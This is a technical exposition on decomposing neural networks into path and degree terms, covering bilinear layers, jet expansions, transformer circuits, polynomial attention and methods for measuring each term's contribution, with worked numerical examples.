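When its input is normalised, a bilinear layer outputs a ratio of two quadratics, which is generally not a polynomial. For example, a layer that multiplies the two normalised coordinates of a two-dimensional input produces 2x_1x_2/(x_1² + x_2²). This always lies between −1 and 1, whereas every non-constant polynomial is unbounded. The inputs (3, 4) and (30, 40) both give 0.96, so scaling the input no longer separates the terms by degree.

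The numerator, B(r, r), still splits over the parts of r. But s depends on every part of r, so the size of each term does too. This dependence is only through the single number s, whereas in a ReLU layer the parts jointly determine whether each hidden unit is active.

One remedy is to replace s with its average over a dataset. Dividing W and V by this average gives an ordinary bilinear layer, and the matrices can also absorb the gains. LayerNorm also subtracts the vector's mean and adds a learned offset. The subtraction is linear, so W and V can absorb it, and the offset becomes a bias. For batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, the replacement is usually exact, because the trained network already uses averages from its training data.

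Replacing the scale in RMSNorm or LayerNorm with a fixed average is an approximation, and its errors grow with degree. Without biases, a term of degree k includes k − 1 layer uses, each with a factor of 1/s². If the true scales for some input are 10% above average at every layer, using the averages makes a term of degree 2 too large by 21% and a term of degree 8 too large by a factor of 3.8.

Alternatively, a researcher can run the network on one input, record the scale at each layer and treat it as a constant. The path terms then sum exactly to the network's output for that input, but generally not for any other. In the two-coordinate example, the recorded value of s² for (3, 4) is 12.5, so the layer becomes x_1x_2/12.5. At (6, 8) this formula gives 3.84, but the real layer still gives 0.96. Deleting a path term causes a similar problem, because the recorded scales stay the same, whereas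 a running network would recompute them.

The normalisation after the last layer complicates the expansion less. Only a linear map follows it, so for a given input it divides every path term by the same number and preserves their relative sizes. Multiplying each layer's output by a constant, as Dherin and Munn did, keeps the whole network polynomial.

### Other nonlinear blocks

*The residual expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed writing a transformer's output as a sum of nonlinear paths, each a chain of attention and MLP layers. For an attention layer A followed by an MLP M, this means replacing M(x + A(x)) with M(x) + M(A(x)). A commenter, Joseph Miller, pointed out that the two expressions are not generally equal when M is nonlinear, and the post's author agreed and marked the mathematics as wrong.

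Suppose x is 3, A(x) is 1, and M squares its input. Then M(x + A(x)) is 4² = 16, while the separate paths M(x) + M(A(x)) give 9 + 1 = 10. The missing 6 is the cross term, 2 × 3 × 1. For a general M, there may be no finite list of cross terms to add. PolyNet has separate F(x) and F(F(x)) terms only because its architecture includes a branch for each.

Miller distinguished the faulty sum from two descriptions that hold for nonlinear networks. The first is a drawing of each separate path from input to output, with no claim that the output is the sum of the paths. The second is a formula for each layer's input as the sum of everything earlier layers added to the stream, without splitting the layer's output.

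The expansion of Chen and colleagues, with its adjustable weights and remainder, produces a sum of paths for general smooth blocks. They call each truncated Taylor series a jet. Its order is the degree at which it stops, and its centre is the point around which it is taken. The centre can be a function of the network's input, so a jet can represent part of a computation before anyone runs the network. For a network with two blocks, they replace F_2(x + F_1(x)) with two weighted jets of F_2, one centred on x and one on F_1(x). The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The stream then has four parts: x, which skips both blocks; F_1(x), which uses only the first; the weighted jet centred on x, which uses only the second; and the weighted jet centred on F_1(x), which uses both. A transformer also normalises the final stream before making its prediction, so Chen and colleagues expand that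 step around the same four parts, with new weights. This gives four input-to-output paths plus the remainder, and a network with L blocks gives 2^L paths.

The squaring example shows what the remainder contains. The table evaluates jets centred on 3 and 1 at their sum, 4, with equal weights.

| Order of jet | Centred on 3 | Centred on 1 | Average | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
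| 1 | 15 | 7 | 11 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

At order 2 there is no remainder, because a quadratic equals its second-order Taylor series. But both jets now equal the whole function, so each path contributes 8 and the expansion no longer separates the effects of 3 and 1. The bilinear expansion separates them exactly, as 9 + 6 + 1.

The paths also depend on the weights. At order 1, putting all the weight on the jet centred on 3 reduces the remainder from 5 to 1 but removes the other path. Chen and colleagues allow the weights to be optimised in this way for each input. They acknowledge that the expansion is not unique and that the size of the remainder can only be found by experiment. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, also presents the result as paths together with remainders.

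The close match in direction reported in 2024 was an average over 100 sentences for several GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The plots omit one second-order result for GPT-2 large because its similarity was low, so a higher order does not guarantee a closer match. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so an expansion that points the same way as the true output but is half as long would score 1, even though its remainder is as large as the expansion itself.

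Chen and colleagues also examined individual paths. A path that avoids attention depends only on the current token (a word or piece of a word), so they could compute which next tokens it favours for the entire vocabulary without any text. In the language model Llama-2-7B, paths through MLP 18 favoured the endings "-ing" and "-ity", and disabling that MLP lowered the model's scores for them by 9.69 and 11.93. The evidence for attention heads, the units within an attention layer, was weaker. Disabling four heads in another model, OLMo-7B, lowered the relevant scores by only 0.157, 0.0093, 0.0019 and 0.0001. Chen and colleagues suggest that other components may perform the same function, and that the paths they selected cover only part of what a head does.

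They also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which had been trained further to make it less likely to produce toxic text. The original scored 21.25 on a standard toxicity test, and the chat version scored 0. The probability that the attention-free paths gave to toxic word pairs fell by only 2%, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. With the most provocative prompts, the chat version still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original. They concluded that the training had mostly hidden the model's toxic associations instead of removing them. The prompt results support this, but the word-pair measure leaves out every path through attention, and the training may have changed those paths more.

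## The parallel with attention-only transformers

Attention layers also have an exact path expansion if the weights each layer uses to mix positions in the text are held fixed. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used this expansion to analyse one- and two-layer transformers without MLPs, and credited Dong and colleagues with deriving the same structure earlier. Sharkey later extended the expansion to include a bilinear layer.

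### Heads, patterns and circuits

An embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector, and an unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector at each position into logits, which are scores for each possible next token. In this section, x stands for all the embedded vectors together and x_i for the whole vector at position i.

The heads of an attention layer work in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream separately. A head takes a weighted average of the vectors at the current and earlier positions and multiplies it by a matrix W_OV:

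h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

The weights A_ij are the head's attention pattern and depend on a second matrix, W_QK. The head computes a score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j for each pair of positions. Softmax then exponentiates the scores for position i and divides the results by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

If the pattern did not depend on x, the head would be linear. Elhage and colleagues therefore consider running the model twice on the same text. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns in place of freshly computed ones. With the patterns frozen, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. If h runs over the heads of the first layer and g over those of the second, the residual stream after two layers is

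r_2 = x + Σ_h h(x) + Σ_g g(x) + Σ_g Σ_h g(h(x))

With H heads in each layer, this sum has 1 + 2H + H² terms. Most models in the paper have 12 heads per layer, which gives 169.

The first term, the direct path, depends only on the current token, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The next two groups contain the single-head terms. Each head has an OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, a table of how much the head changes the logit of every token when it attends to a given token. In the first layer, a head's attention scores come from its QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, a table of scores for every pair of tokens. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. By a summary measure of the OV circuits, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied, raising the logits of the tokens they attended to.

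The last group contains the virtual heads, in which a second-layer head reads the output of a first-layer head. A virtual head has its own attention pattern, A_g A_h, and its own matrix, the product of the two W_OV matrices. If both heads put all their weight on the previous position, their virtual head moves information from two positions back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attended to the previous token but none that attended two tokens back, and suggested that virtual heads may already do this.

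In a deeper model, a path goes through either the skip connection or one of H heads at each layer, so L layers give (1 + H)^L paths.

### Measuring the importance of terms by order

The order of a term is the number of heads it passes through. A running model never computes the virtual heads' outputs separately, so a researcher cannot simply set them to zero. Computing every term one by one would work, but the cost would grow exponentially with depth. Elhage and colleagues devised a procedure that removes all terms above a chosen order with a few ordinary runs:

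1. Run the model and save all its attention patterns. Every later run uses these saved patterns.
2. Run the model again and save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream instead. Record the loss.
3. Run the model again and save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. Record the loss, and repeat this step for each higher order.

In run 2, the stream contains only the embeddings, so the loss is that of the direct path alone. The saved outputs are the single-head terms h(x) and g(x). Run 3 adds them to the stream and gives the loss for orders 0 and 1 together. In this run, the second layer's input is x + Σ_h h(x), so its saved outputs include the virtual heads. Run 4 reproduces a two-layer model in full, and a model with L layers needs L + 2 runs. The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of the added order.

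Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1. The first layer's only head doubles its input, and the second layer's only head triples its own. The full output is 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. Runs 2, 3 and 4 give 1, 6 and 12, so the single heads together add 5 and the virtual head adds 6.

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues measured, virtual heads had only a small marginal effect on the loss. Splitting the single-head terms by layer suggested that the second layer was the one to study. They concluded that work on two-layer models should focus on the direct path and the single heads. However, they expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, partly because the number of two-head combinations grows with the square of the depth and the number of three-head combinations with its cube. They also warned that normalisation makes it hard to compare terms that pass through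 different sets of layers.

### Composition inside the attention pattern

The procedure measures only V-composition, in which an earlier head changes the information that a later head moves. An earlier head can also change where the later head takes its information from. The scores of a second-layer head are r_iᵀ W_QK r_j, where r is the residual stream after the first layer. Since r = x + Σ_h h(x), with H first-layer heads each score expands into (1 + H)² terms: one with no first-layer head, H with a head only on the i side, H with a head only on the j side, and H² with a head on each side. A head on the side of i, the position that receives information, gives Q-composition, and one on the side of j, the source, gives K-composition.

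Elhage and colleagues found that K-composition was essential to their two-layer model. If a text contains token A followed by B, and A appears again later, certain second-layer heads attend to B and raise its logit. These induction heads depend on a first-layer head that copies information about each token to the next position. B's position then contains the information that A came before it, which the second-layer head matches against the current token. Induction heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

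To find out which heads compose, the paper compares their weights. The V-composition score of heads h and g is

‖W_OV^g W_OV^h‖ / (‖W_OV^g‖ ‖W_OV^h‖)

where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The K-composition score uses W_QK^g instead of W_OV^g, and the Q-composition score uses its transpose. Each score lies between 0 and 1 and is large when the later head reads the directions that the earlier head writes to. Because random matrices also overlap a little, the paper subtracts their average score.

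The published diagram of composition between heads was wrong because the software, to save time, had moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other. This preserves eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. For example, if M = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and N = [[0, 0], [0, 1]], then MN has norm 1 but NM is zero. The diagram showed significant composition only between the induction heads and the previous-token head in the first layer, and only of the K type. That link remains in the corrected diagram, but more heads compose, and two induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected only this diagram, so the measured losses still support the conclusion that virtual heads contribute little in this model.

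### One bilinear layer after attention

Elhage and colleagues also expanded the input of an MLP neuron after one attention layer into 1 + H terms, one for the embeddings and one for each head. They could not continue past the neuron's activation function. Sharkey replaced the MLP with a bilinear layer, whose input is r = x + Σ_h h(x). Its output is

B(r, r) = B(x, x) + Σ_h B(h(x), x) + Σ_h B(x, h(x)) + Σ_h Σ_h′ B(h(x), h′(x))

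Both inputs bypass attention in the first group, only one comes from a head in the second and third, and both come from heads in the last. The bilinear layer therefore has (1 + H)² terms, or 169 with 12 heads. Adding the direct path and the single heads gives 182 terms for the whole one-layer transformer. With the symmetric B, the second and third groups are equal, and swapping the two heads in a term of the last group doesn't change it, which leaves 91 different terms in the bilinear part.

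A two-layer attention-only model also has 169 terms, but 144 of them consist of one head followed by another. In Sharkey's model, the corresponding 144 terms multiply the outputs of two heads from the same layer. At position i, such a term is

Σ_j Σ_k A^h_ij A^h′_ik B(W_OV^h x_j, W_OV^h′ x_k)

so the two heads can bring in different tokens, from positions j and k. Sharkey writes the two patterns next to each other as A^h A^h′. That notation should not be read as a matrix product, which would describe a virtual head.

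The terms with one head can remove a limitation that Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer attention-only models. If a single head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at", because the attention pattern depends on "keep" and the current token, but what the head adds to the logits depends only on "keep". The term B(h(x), x) multiplies the information fetched from "keep" by the current token, "in" or "at", so it can favour a different continuation for each.

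Deeper transformers have far more terms. If the residual stream contains N path terms before a block, it contains M = (1 + H)N after the block's attention layer, where H is the number of heads, and M + M² after its bilinear layer. Starting from one term, with 12 heads per attention layer, there are 182 terms after one block and 5,600,322 after two.

### A composition score for two bilinear layers

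The V-composition score has a natural counterpart for bilinear layers. The version below is derived by analogy and has not been tested on a trained network.

Let b²_oji and b¹_ikl be the symmetric bilinear tensors of layers 2 and 1, where the raised numbers are labels, not powers. When layer 2 multiplies x by the output of layer 1, the coefficients of B_2(x, B_1(x, x)) are

c_ojkl = Σ_i b²_oji b¹_ikl

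and the score is ‖c‖ / (‖b²‖ ‖b¹‖), again using the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 0 if layer 2 reads none of the directions that layer 1 writes to, and it cannot exceed 1. One score covers both slots of layer 2 because B_2 is symmetric. Attention needs separate Q and K scores because W_QK generally is not.

For vectors of 512 numbers, c would have about 69 billion entries, but its norm requires only two 512 × 512 matrices:

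‖c‖² = Σ_ii′ G_ii′ K_ii′, with G_ii′ = Σ_oj b²_oji b²_oji′ and K_ii′ = Σ_kl b¹_ikl b¹_i′kl

Both can be computed directly from the layers' weight matrices, without building either tensor. If a random rotation is applied to the directions that layer 1 writes to, the average squared score is 1/n for n-dimensional vectors. The chance level for the score is therefore about 1/√n, or 0.044 for n = 512.

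In the earlier worked example, the score is 1 because layer 2 reads only the coordinate that layer 1 writes to. With the layers swapped, the score is 0.71 because layer 2 now reads both coordinates and layer 1 writes to only one. With two coordinates, 0.71 is also the chance level.

A high score does not guarantee a large cubic component. For example, in a 512-dimensional stream, layer 1 might add (x_1x_2, −x_1²) to the first two coordinates, and layer 2 might add x_1² + x_2², computed from the stream it receives, to a third. The score is then 0.71, far above chance, but the cubic term is 2(x_1 · x_1x_2 − x_2 · x_1²), which is zero for every input. The score is computed from a path's coefficients before the copies of x are multiplied together, so it includes coefficients that later cancel. It also leaves out the path in which both inputs of layer 2 come from layer 1, which would need its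 own score.

### What freezing hides

The attention and bilinear expansions both multiply out sums, contain a direct path, and let researchers group terms by how many times they use a layer. In a bilinear stack without biases, this also groups the terms by degree. In an attention-only model with frozen attention patterns, every term has degree 1, however many heads it contains, so scaling the input cannot separate the terms.

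The number of paths also grows more slowly in attention-only transformers. An attention path is a chain that passes through each layer at most once, so a model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13^12 paths, about 23 trillion, which is far fewer than the number of trees in a 12-layer bilinear stack.

Because bilinear paths branch, the term-importance procedure does not separate degrees in a bilinear stack. For example, if a stream starts at 1, the first layer adds twice the square of its input, and the second layer adds three times the square of its input, then the terms of degree 1 to 4 are 1, 5, 12 and 12, and the output is 30. The procedure, which saves layer outputs and adds them back in, gives 1, then 6, then 30. The last step adds the cubic and quartic terms together because the procedure limits how many layers can feed into one another in sequence, and both terms have layer 1 feeding layer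 2.

Chains are not unique to attention, though. A researcher can also freeze a bilinear layer by recording the stream that enters it and holding one of its two inputs at that value. If s_0 and s_1 are the recorded inputs to the two layers, the frozen network computes

x + B_1(s_0, x) + B_2(s_1, x) + B_2(s_1, B_1(s_0, x))

These four chains are all linear in x and sum to the correct output for the recorded input. Replacing s_0 with x and s_1 with x + B_1(x, x) splits each of the last two terms in two and restores the six paths. Freezing treats one branch at each layer as a constant, which turns the trees into chains.

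An attention pattern also depends on the stream, so freezing it hides branches too. If one token of the text changes, the frozen model keeps the old attention weights, but the real model may attend elsewhere. Induction heads show how much this can hide. The virtual heads contributed little to the loss, and the term-importance procedure attributes the benefit of an induction head to a single second-layer head. But that head needs the previous-token head in the first layer to form the right pattern. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" stresses that its result about virtual heads has no bearing on Q- and K-composition.

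Composition of this kind also matters in GPT-2, a larger model that includes MLPs. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) maps how earlier heads directly affect later heads' attention scores when the model has to name the recipient in a sentence with two people. The connections it finds generally affect how well GPT-2 performs this task. An expansion with frozen attention patterns leaves out all of these connections.

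### Attention without softmax

If the pattern itself were a polynomial, there would be no need to freeze it. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* tests a form of attention that removes the softmax and multiplies two scores, each with its own matrix:

A_ij = (x_iᵀ M_1 x_j)(x_iᵀ M_2 x_j)

The output is still Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j. Each term contains two copies of x_i and three of x_j, so the layer has degree 5 in the embedded text. The simplest version uses the same matrix twice, which squares the score and keeps the degree at 5.

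Each use of such an attention layer joins five branches of a tree, so in an attention-only stack with skip connections, a path that uses these layers u times has degree 4u + 1. The highest degree for L layers is 5^L. If a bilinear layer follows every attention layer, the highest degree grows tenfold per pair and reaches 10^18 after 18 pairs. These results assume no normalisation.

With one head per layer, two of these attention layers have 34 paths, compared with four chains for frozen attention. The second layer accounts for 32 of them, because each of its five inputs (two on the query side, two on the key side and one value) can be either x or the output of the first layer. Q- and K-composition therefore appear as ordinary path terms. However, the sum is far longer, and the attention weights no longer behave like those of an average, since they don't add up to 1 and can be negative. For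 example, scores of 2 and −1 give a weight of −2.

The post also claims that these networks are scale-invariant, meaning that scaling a direction in an early layer leaves its relative effects on later components unchanged. This holds for a single bilinear layer when its whole input is scaled, since B(ax, ax) = a²B(x, x). It generally fails with skip connections, because scaling the input changes the relative sizes of the terms of different degree, as in the earlier worked example. In a comment, the post's author acknowledges that a scaled direction also interacts with the other directions in the stream, which the single-layer formula leaves out.

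Polynomial attention can take less computation than standard attention on long texts. For n tokens and heads that work with vectors of d numbers, the computation for standard attention grows as n²d, while a rearrangement of the polynomial version reduces this to nd³. The polynomial version therefore takes less once n exceeds d², which is 16,384 tokens when d = 128. The post gives this figure as 1,600, apparently by mistake. But the polynomial pattern is less flexible, because its matrix has at most d² independent rows, while a softmax pattern can have up to n.

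The author trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, a collection of web text, and compared how long each took to reach a loss of 3.0. The models combined either bilinear or SwiGLU MLPs with either softmax or polynomial attention. The choice of MLP made almost no difference. Models with polynomial attention took slightly longer, which accounts for most of the 4% more data needed by the model with both bilinear MLPs and polynomial attention.

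These results are encouraging but do not settle how well polynomial attention performs. Polynomial attention has twice as many query and key matrices, so those models had about 10% more parameters. Softmax attention also ran much faster because it had specialised GPU code, which the author corrected for by assuming equal time per training step. In earlier runs at about the size of the smallest GPT-2, the modified models did much worse. The author suspects that the training code disadvantaged them because others had tuned it for softmax attention at that size, but did not run the wider search over settings needed to check this. Given these caveats, the author estimates that polynomial attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention.

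The trained models were not exact polynomials either, because they used RMSNorm and normalised the query and key vectors. The author says RMSNorm can be made to fit the framework but query and key normalisation cannot. The 4% figure therefore does not measure the penalty for using a transformer to which the polynomial expansion applies exactly.

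## Computing what each degree or path contributes

A deep bilinear stack has too many paths to list, but two methods can compute its degree components for a given input without doing so. One stores the components separately during a single forward pass. The other runs many ordinary forward passes, each on the input multiplied by a different complex number, and recovers the components from the outputs.

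### A forward pass that keeps the degrees apart

A graded forward pass stores the residual stream as separate parts r^(1), r^(2), …, r^(K), one for each degree up to a chosen maximum K. At the start, r^(1) is x and the other parts are zero. Each layer then updates every part by

r^(k) ← r^(k) + P Σ_(i+j=k) (W r^(i)) ⊙ (V r^(j))

where the right-hand side uses the parts as they were before the layer. For k = 3, the sum includes both i = 1, j = 2 and i = 2, j = 1, so the weights don't need to be symmetric. After the last layer, r^(k) equals f_k. Multiplication never lowers the degree, so the parts up to K are exact even though the pass discards everything above K.

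In the earlier example, layer 1 adds ab to the second coordinate and layer 2 adds the square of the second coordinate to the first. For the input (2, 3), r^(1) is (2, 3), and layer 1 sets r^(2) to (0, 6). The second coordinate then has a part 3 of degree 1 and a part 6 of degree 2. Layer 2 adds 3 × 3 = 9 at degree 2, 3 × 6 + 6 × 3 = 36 at degree 3 and 6 × 6 = 36 at degree 4 to the first coordinate. Together with the original 2 at degree 1, these are the four values found earlier by multiplying out the formula.

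The graded pass needs K − 1 times as many multiplications by W, V and P as an ordinary pass. It also needs K(K − 1)/2 elementwise products, but with vectors of 512 numbers, these take less compute than the matrix multiplications unless K exceeds about 3,000. Computing f_1 to f_4 therefore takes roughly three times as much work as running the network once, regardless of the network's depth. If the layers have biases, an extra part r^(0) holds the constants and the same rule applies.

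The graded pass is a special case of Taylor-mode automatic differentiation, a standard way to compute higher derivatives of a program. *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series* (2022) describes this method as evaluating a function with operators that act on polynomials instead of numbers. Here the polynomial is f(tx) = t f_1(x) + t² f_2(x) + …, and the parts of the stream are its coefficients. *Learning Differential Equations that are Easy to Solve* (Kelly, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) gives the same rule for products. It reports that, for derivatives of order K, the computation grows as K² or K log K in Taylor mode, depending on the operations, but exponentially when differentiating K times in succession. In its tests, Taylor mode cut the running time by a factor of about ten for K as low as 3.

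Taylor mode is not always faster at low orders, though. *Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation* (Dangel, Zeinhofer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version in JAX, a widely used numerical library, took 50% longer than repeated differentiation to compute a Laplacian, the sum of a function's second derivatives along every input direction. The network tested had 50 input directions, but a graded pass follows only the direction of x, so the result may not carry over. The paper also defines its kth coefficient as a derivative, which equals k! times f_k, so the degree-4 part in the example would appear as 864 instead of 36.

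### Running the network on rotated inputs

The other method needs no change to the forward pass except support for complex numbers. Since f(cx) = c f_1(x) + c² f_2(x) + …, running the network at enough values of c gives enough equations to solve for the components. With real values of c, small rounding errors grow into large errors at high degrees. Complex numbers of length 1 work better. Let ω = e^(2πi/N), so that 1, ω, ω², …, ω^(N−1) are N equally spaced points on a circle, known as the N-th roots of unity. Running the network on each ω^j x gives

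f_k(x) = (1/N) Σ_j ω^(−jk) f(ω^j x), with j running from 0 to N − 1

This is a discrete Fourier transform. In run j, the component of degree m gains a factor of ω^(jm). The factor ω^(−jk) cancels this if m and k are equal or differ by a multiple of N. Otherwise the values of that component are spread evenly around a circle and average to zero.

Bornemann (2009), in *Accuracy and Stability of Computing High-Order Derivatives of Analytic Functions*, notes that the formula is exact for a polynomial of degree d if there are more than d points. For L layers, N = 2^L + 1 is therefore enough. A stack without biases has no constant term and needs one point fewer. In the worked example, running the network on x, ix, −x and −ix gives 83, 27 − 34i, 7 and 27 + 34i as the first output. Their average is 36, the degree-4 part. The degree-1 part is

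(83 − i(27 − 34i) − 7 + i(27 + 34i))/4 = 2

If N is too small, the method gives only the sum of the parts whose degrees differ by a multiple of N. Even N = 2 can be useful, because it separates odd from even degrees using real numbers, with x and −x as the only inputs. In the example, half the difference between the outputs 83 and 7 is 38, the sum of the parts of degree 1 and 3. Half their sum is 45, the sum of the parts of degree 2 and 4.

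Rounding is a more serious problem in deep stacks. Bornemann shows that the errors are small compared with the largest component but not necessarily compared with the one being computed. Suppose f_8 is a million, f_1 is 0.01, and the computer keeps seven significant digits. The rounding error is then around 0.1, ten times f_1. Dividing the input by 10 first reduces f_8 to 0.01 and f_1 to 0.001, so seven digits are enough for both, and multiplying the second by 10 recovers f_1. The best scale depends strongly on the degree, though, and Bornemann found that no single scale works for all degrees once they reach about 100. A seven-layer stack reaches degree 128. The graded pass avoids this because it never adds parts of different degrees.

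Both methods require a polynomial network. If the network has normalisation, every run must use scales frozen at their values for the original input, which has the limitations described earlier.

### Finding which layers produced a component

To trace a component back to particular layers, multiply each layer's output by a number λ_l. For two layers, with Q_l again short for B_l(x, x), the network becomes

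r_2 = x + λ_1 Q_1 + λ_2 Q_2 + 2λ_1λ_2 B_2(x, Q_1) + λ_1²λ_2 B_2(Q_1, Q_1)

The power of λ_l in each term is the number of times that term's path uses layer l. Layer 1's multiplier is squared in the last term because both inputs to layer 2 come from layer 1.

A lesion sets one multiplier to zero, which removes a layer's output but leaves its skip connection in place. Lesioning either layer removes three of the five terms. In the worked example at (2, 3), removing layer 1 lowers the first output from 83 to 11, a drop of 72. Removing layer 2 instead lowers it from 83 to 2, a drop of 81. The drops total 153, more than the whole output, because the cubic and quartic terms need both layers and are therefore counted in both drops.

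A lesion removes a larger share of the paths in a deeper stack. Removing any layer from a three-layer stack leaves 6 of its 42 paths, as many as a two-layer stack has. In a twelve-layer stack, the path count falls from an 834-digit number to a 417-digit one. A lesion therefore tests what a layer does on its own and almost everything it does in combination with other layers.

The derivative with respect to λ_1 counts each term once for every use of layer 1. At (2, 3) it is 36 + 2 × 36 = 108, whereas removing the layer changes the output by 72. If all the terms have the same sign, the derivative overstates the effect of removing a layer that some terms use more than once.

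The Fourier method can separate the powers of a multiplier λ_l as well as the degrees, by setting λ_l to successive roots of unity and keeping the input unchanged. The last layer appears at most once in any path, so two runs are enough. The first of L layers can appear up to 2^(L−1) times, so it takes 2^(L−1) + 1 runs. Separating the powers of all the multipliers at once takes 30 runs for three layers and 270 for four.

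Even this does not always isolate a single path. With three layers, both 2B_3(Q_1, Q_2) and 4B_3(x, B_2(x, Q_1)) have the factor λ_1λ_2λ_3. The 20 merged terms of a three-layer stack have only 17 different combinations of powers. A researcher can separate terms with the same combination by computing one of them directly, feeding the chosen vectors into each layer. A term of degree k needs at most k − 1 layer evaluations, and fewer if the same branch occurs more than once, as in the full binary tree. Any particular path therefore takes little computation, but computing the complete list is infeasible. The jet expansions of Chen and colleagues compute every path in their list, so the computation they need grows in proportion to the number of paths.

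### Three measures of contribution

Knowing the value of a term on one input does not settle how much it contributes to the network. At least three measures are in use or follow naturally from the expansion:

- the weight norm, the square root of the sum of a term's squared coefficients;
- the output variance, how much the term varies over a dataset;
- the change in loss, how much worse the network performs when the term is removed.

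The norm, which Chen and colleagues suggest for linear residual networks, can be computed without data. The variance depends on the input distribution, and the change in loss depends on both that distribution and the network's task.

The three can disagree completely. Suppose four layers each add a quadratic term to an output coordinate that no layer reads. The terms are a², 100c², 10b² and −9b², so the output is a² + 100c² + b². On the data, the inputs are independent, a is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and b and c are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 respectively. The loss is the mean squared error, and the full network is always correct.

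| Term removed | Weight norm | Output variance | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100c² | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| 10b² | 10 | 200 | 300 |
| −9b² | 9 | 162 | 243 |
| 10b² and −9b² together | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The term 100c² has the largest norm but hardly matters, because c is always close to zero. The term a² always equals 1, so it has no variance. Removing it shifts every output by 1, but replacing it with its average changes nothing, so whether a term appears important can depend on what replaces it. With this loss and a network that is always correct, replacing a term with its average increases the loss by the term's variance.

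Each of the two b² terms looks essential by every measure when considered alone, but removing both increases the loss by only 3. A list of separate contributions cannot show this. The next section covers cancellation between layers in trained networks.

Variance can also be misleading in a language model. The softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, gives the same output if every logit shifts by the same amount. A term that only causes such shifts may vary greatly between inputs without affecting the loss.

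Removing weights from a trained network can lower its loss. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* reports such a case in a three-layer bilinear classifier of house numbers from street photographs, with biases but no skip connections. The method ranks hidden dimensions by their effect on the norm of the whole network's tensor, and a few dimensions accounted for nearly all of the norm. Removing about 70% of the dimensions left accuracy unchanged. At about 90%, the loss dipped before rising sharply. The paper hypothesises that the network had learned a core that generalises well plus many spurious correlations, and that removing some of these correlations was harmful but removing all of them helped. The method guarantees a limit on how much the tensor's norm changes, but the paper leaves a corresponding limit on the loss to future work.

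### Why variance shares do not add up

Researchers often want to report that a given share of a network's output comes from each degree. Variances only add up to the total if the components are uncorrelated. In general,

Var(f) = Σ_k Var(f_k) + 2 Σ_(j<k) Cov(f_j, f_k)

and the covariances can be as large as the variances.

If a single input z is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the averages of z², z⁴ and z⁶ are 1, 3 and 15. The variance of z³ is therefore 15, and its covariance with z is 3. z and z³ always have the same sign, and their correlation is 3/√15, or about 0.77. If the network computes z³ − 3z, the cubic and linear components have variances of 15 and 9, but the output has a variance of only 6, so their shares of the output variance would be 250% and 150%.

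Splitting each covariance equally between its two components makes the shares add up to 100%. The cubic component then gets 15 − 9 = 6, all of the output's variance, and the linear component gets 9 − 9 = 0. But removing the linear component would raise the variance from 6 to 15, so a component with a share of zero can still affect the output.

Another option is to regroup the polynomial into Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under a standard Gaussian distribution. For example, z³ = (z³ − 3z) + 3z, and the variance of z³ splits exactly into 6 from the cubic part and 9 from the linear part. However, the new linear part contains some of what the network computed with cubic terms, so it no longer corresponds to the direct path.

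Components of odd degree are uncorrelated with those of even degree if x and −x are equally likely. An odd component changes sign when x does and an even one doesn't, so their product takes opposite values at x and −x and averages to zero, as does the odd component itself. Their covariance is therefore zero, and the variance of the output is exactly the variance of its odd part plus that of its even part. Two ordinary runs per input, at x and −x, are enough to measure both. Components within the odd or even part can still be correlated. For example, z² and z⁴ have a correlation of 0.87. If the data isn't symmetric around zero, as with pixel brightness, odd and even components can also be correlated.

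For a small stack, the most informative summary is a table of covariances between the components of different degree. A three-layer network has eight degrees, so its table has 36 different entries, and a graded pass over a dataset computes all of them. Large negative entries off the diagonal show which degrees cancel.

### Comparing whole networks from their weights

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* measures how similar two polynomial networks are without running them on data. Its tensor similarity is a cosine similarity between functions. For networks f and g and Gaussian inputs with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, it is

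E[f(x)·g(x)] / √(E[f(x)·f(x)] E[g(x)·g(x)])

where E is the average over inputs. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. The main result is that these averages can be computed from the weights.

For two quadratic outputs with symmetric interaction matrices A and B,

E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = 2tr(AB) + tr(A)tr(B)

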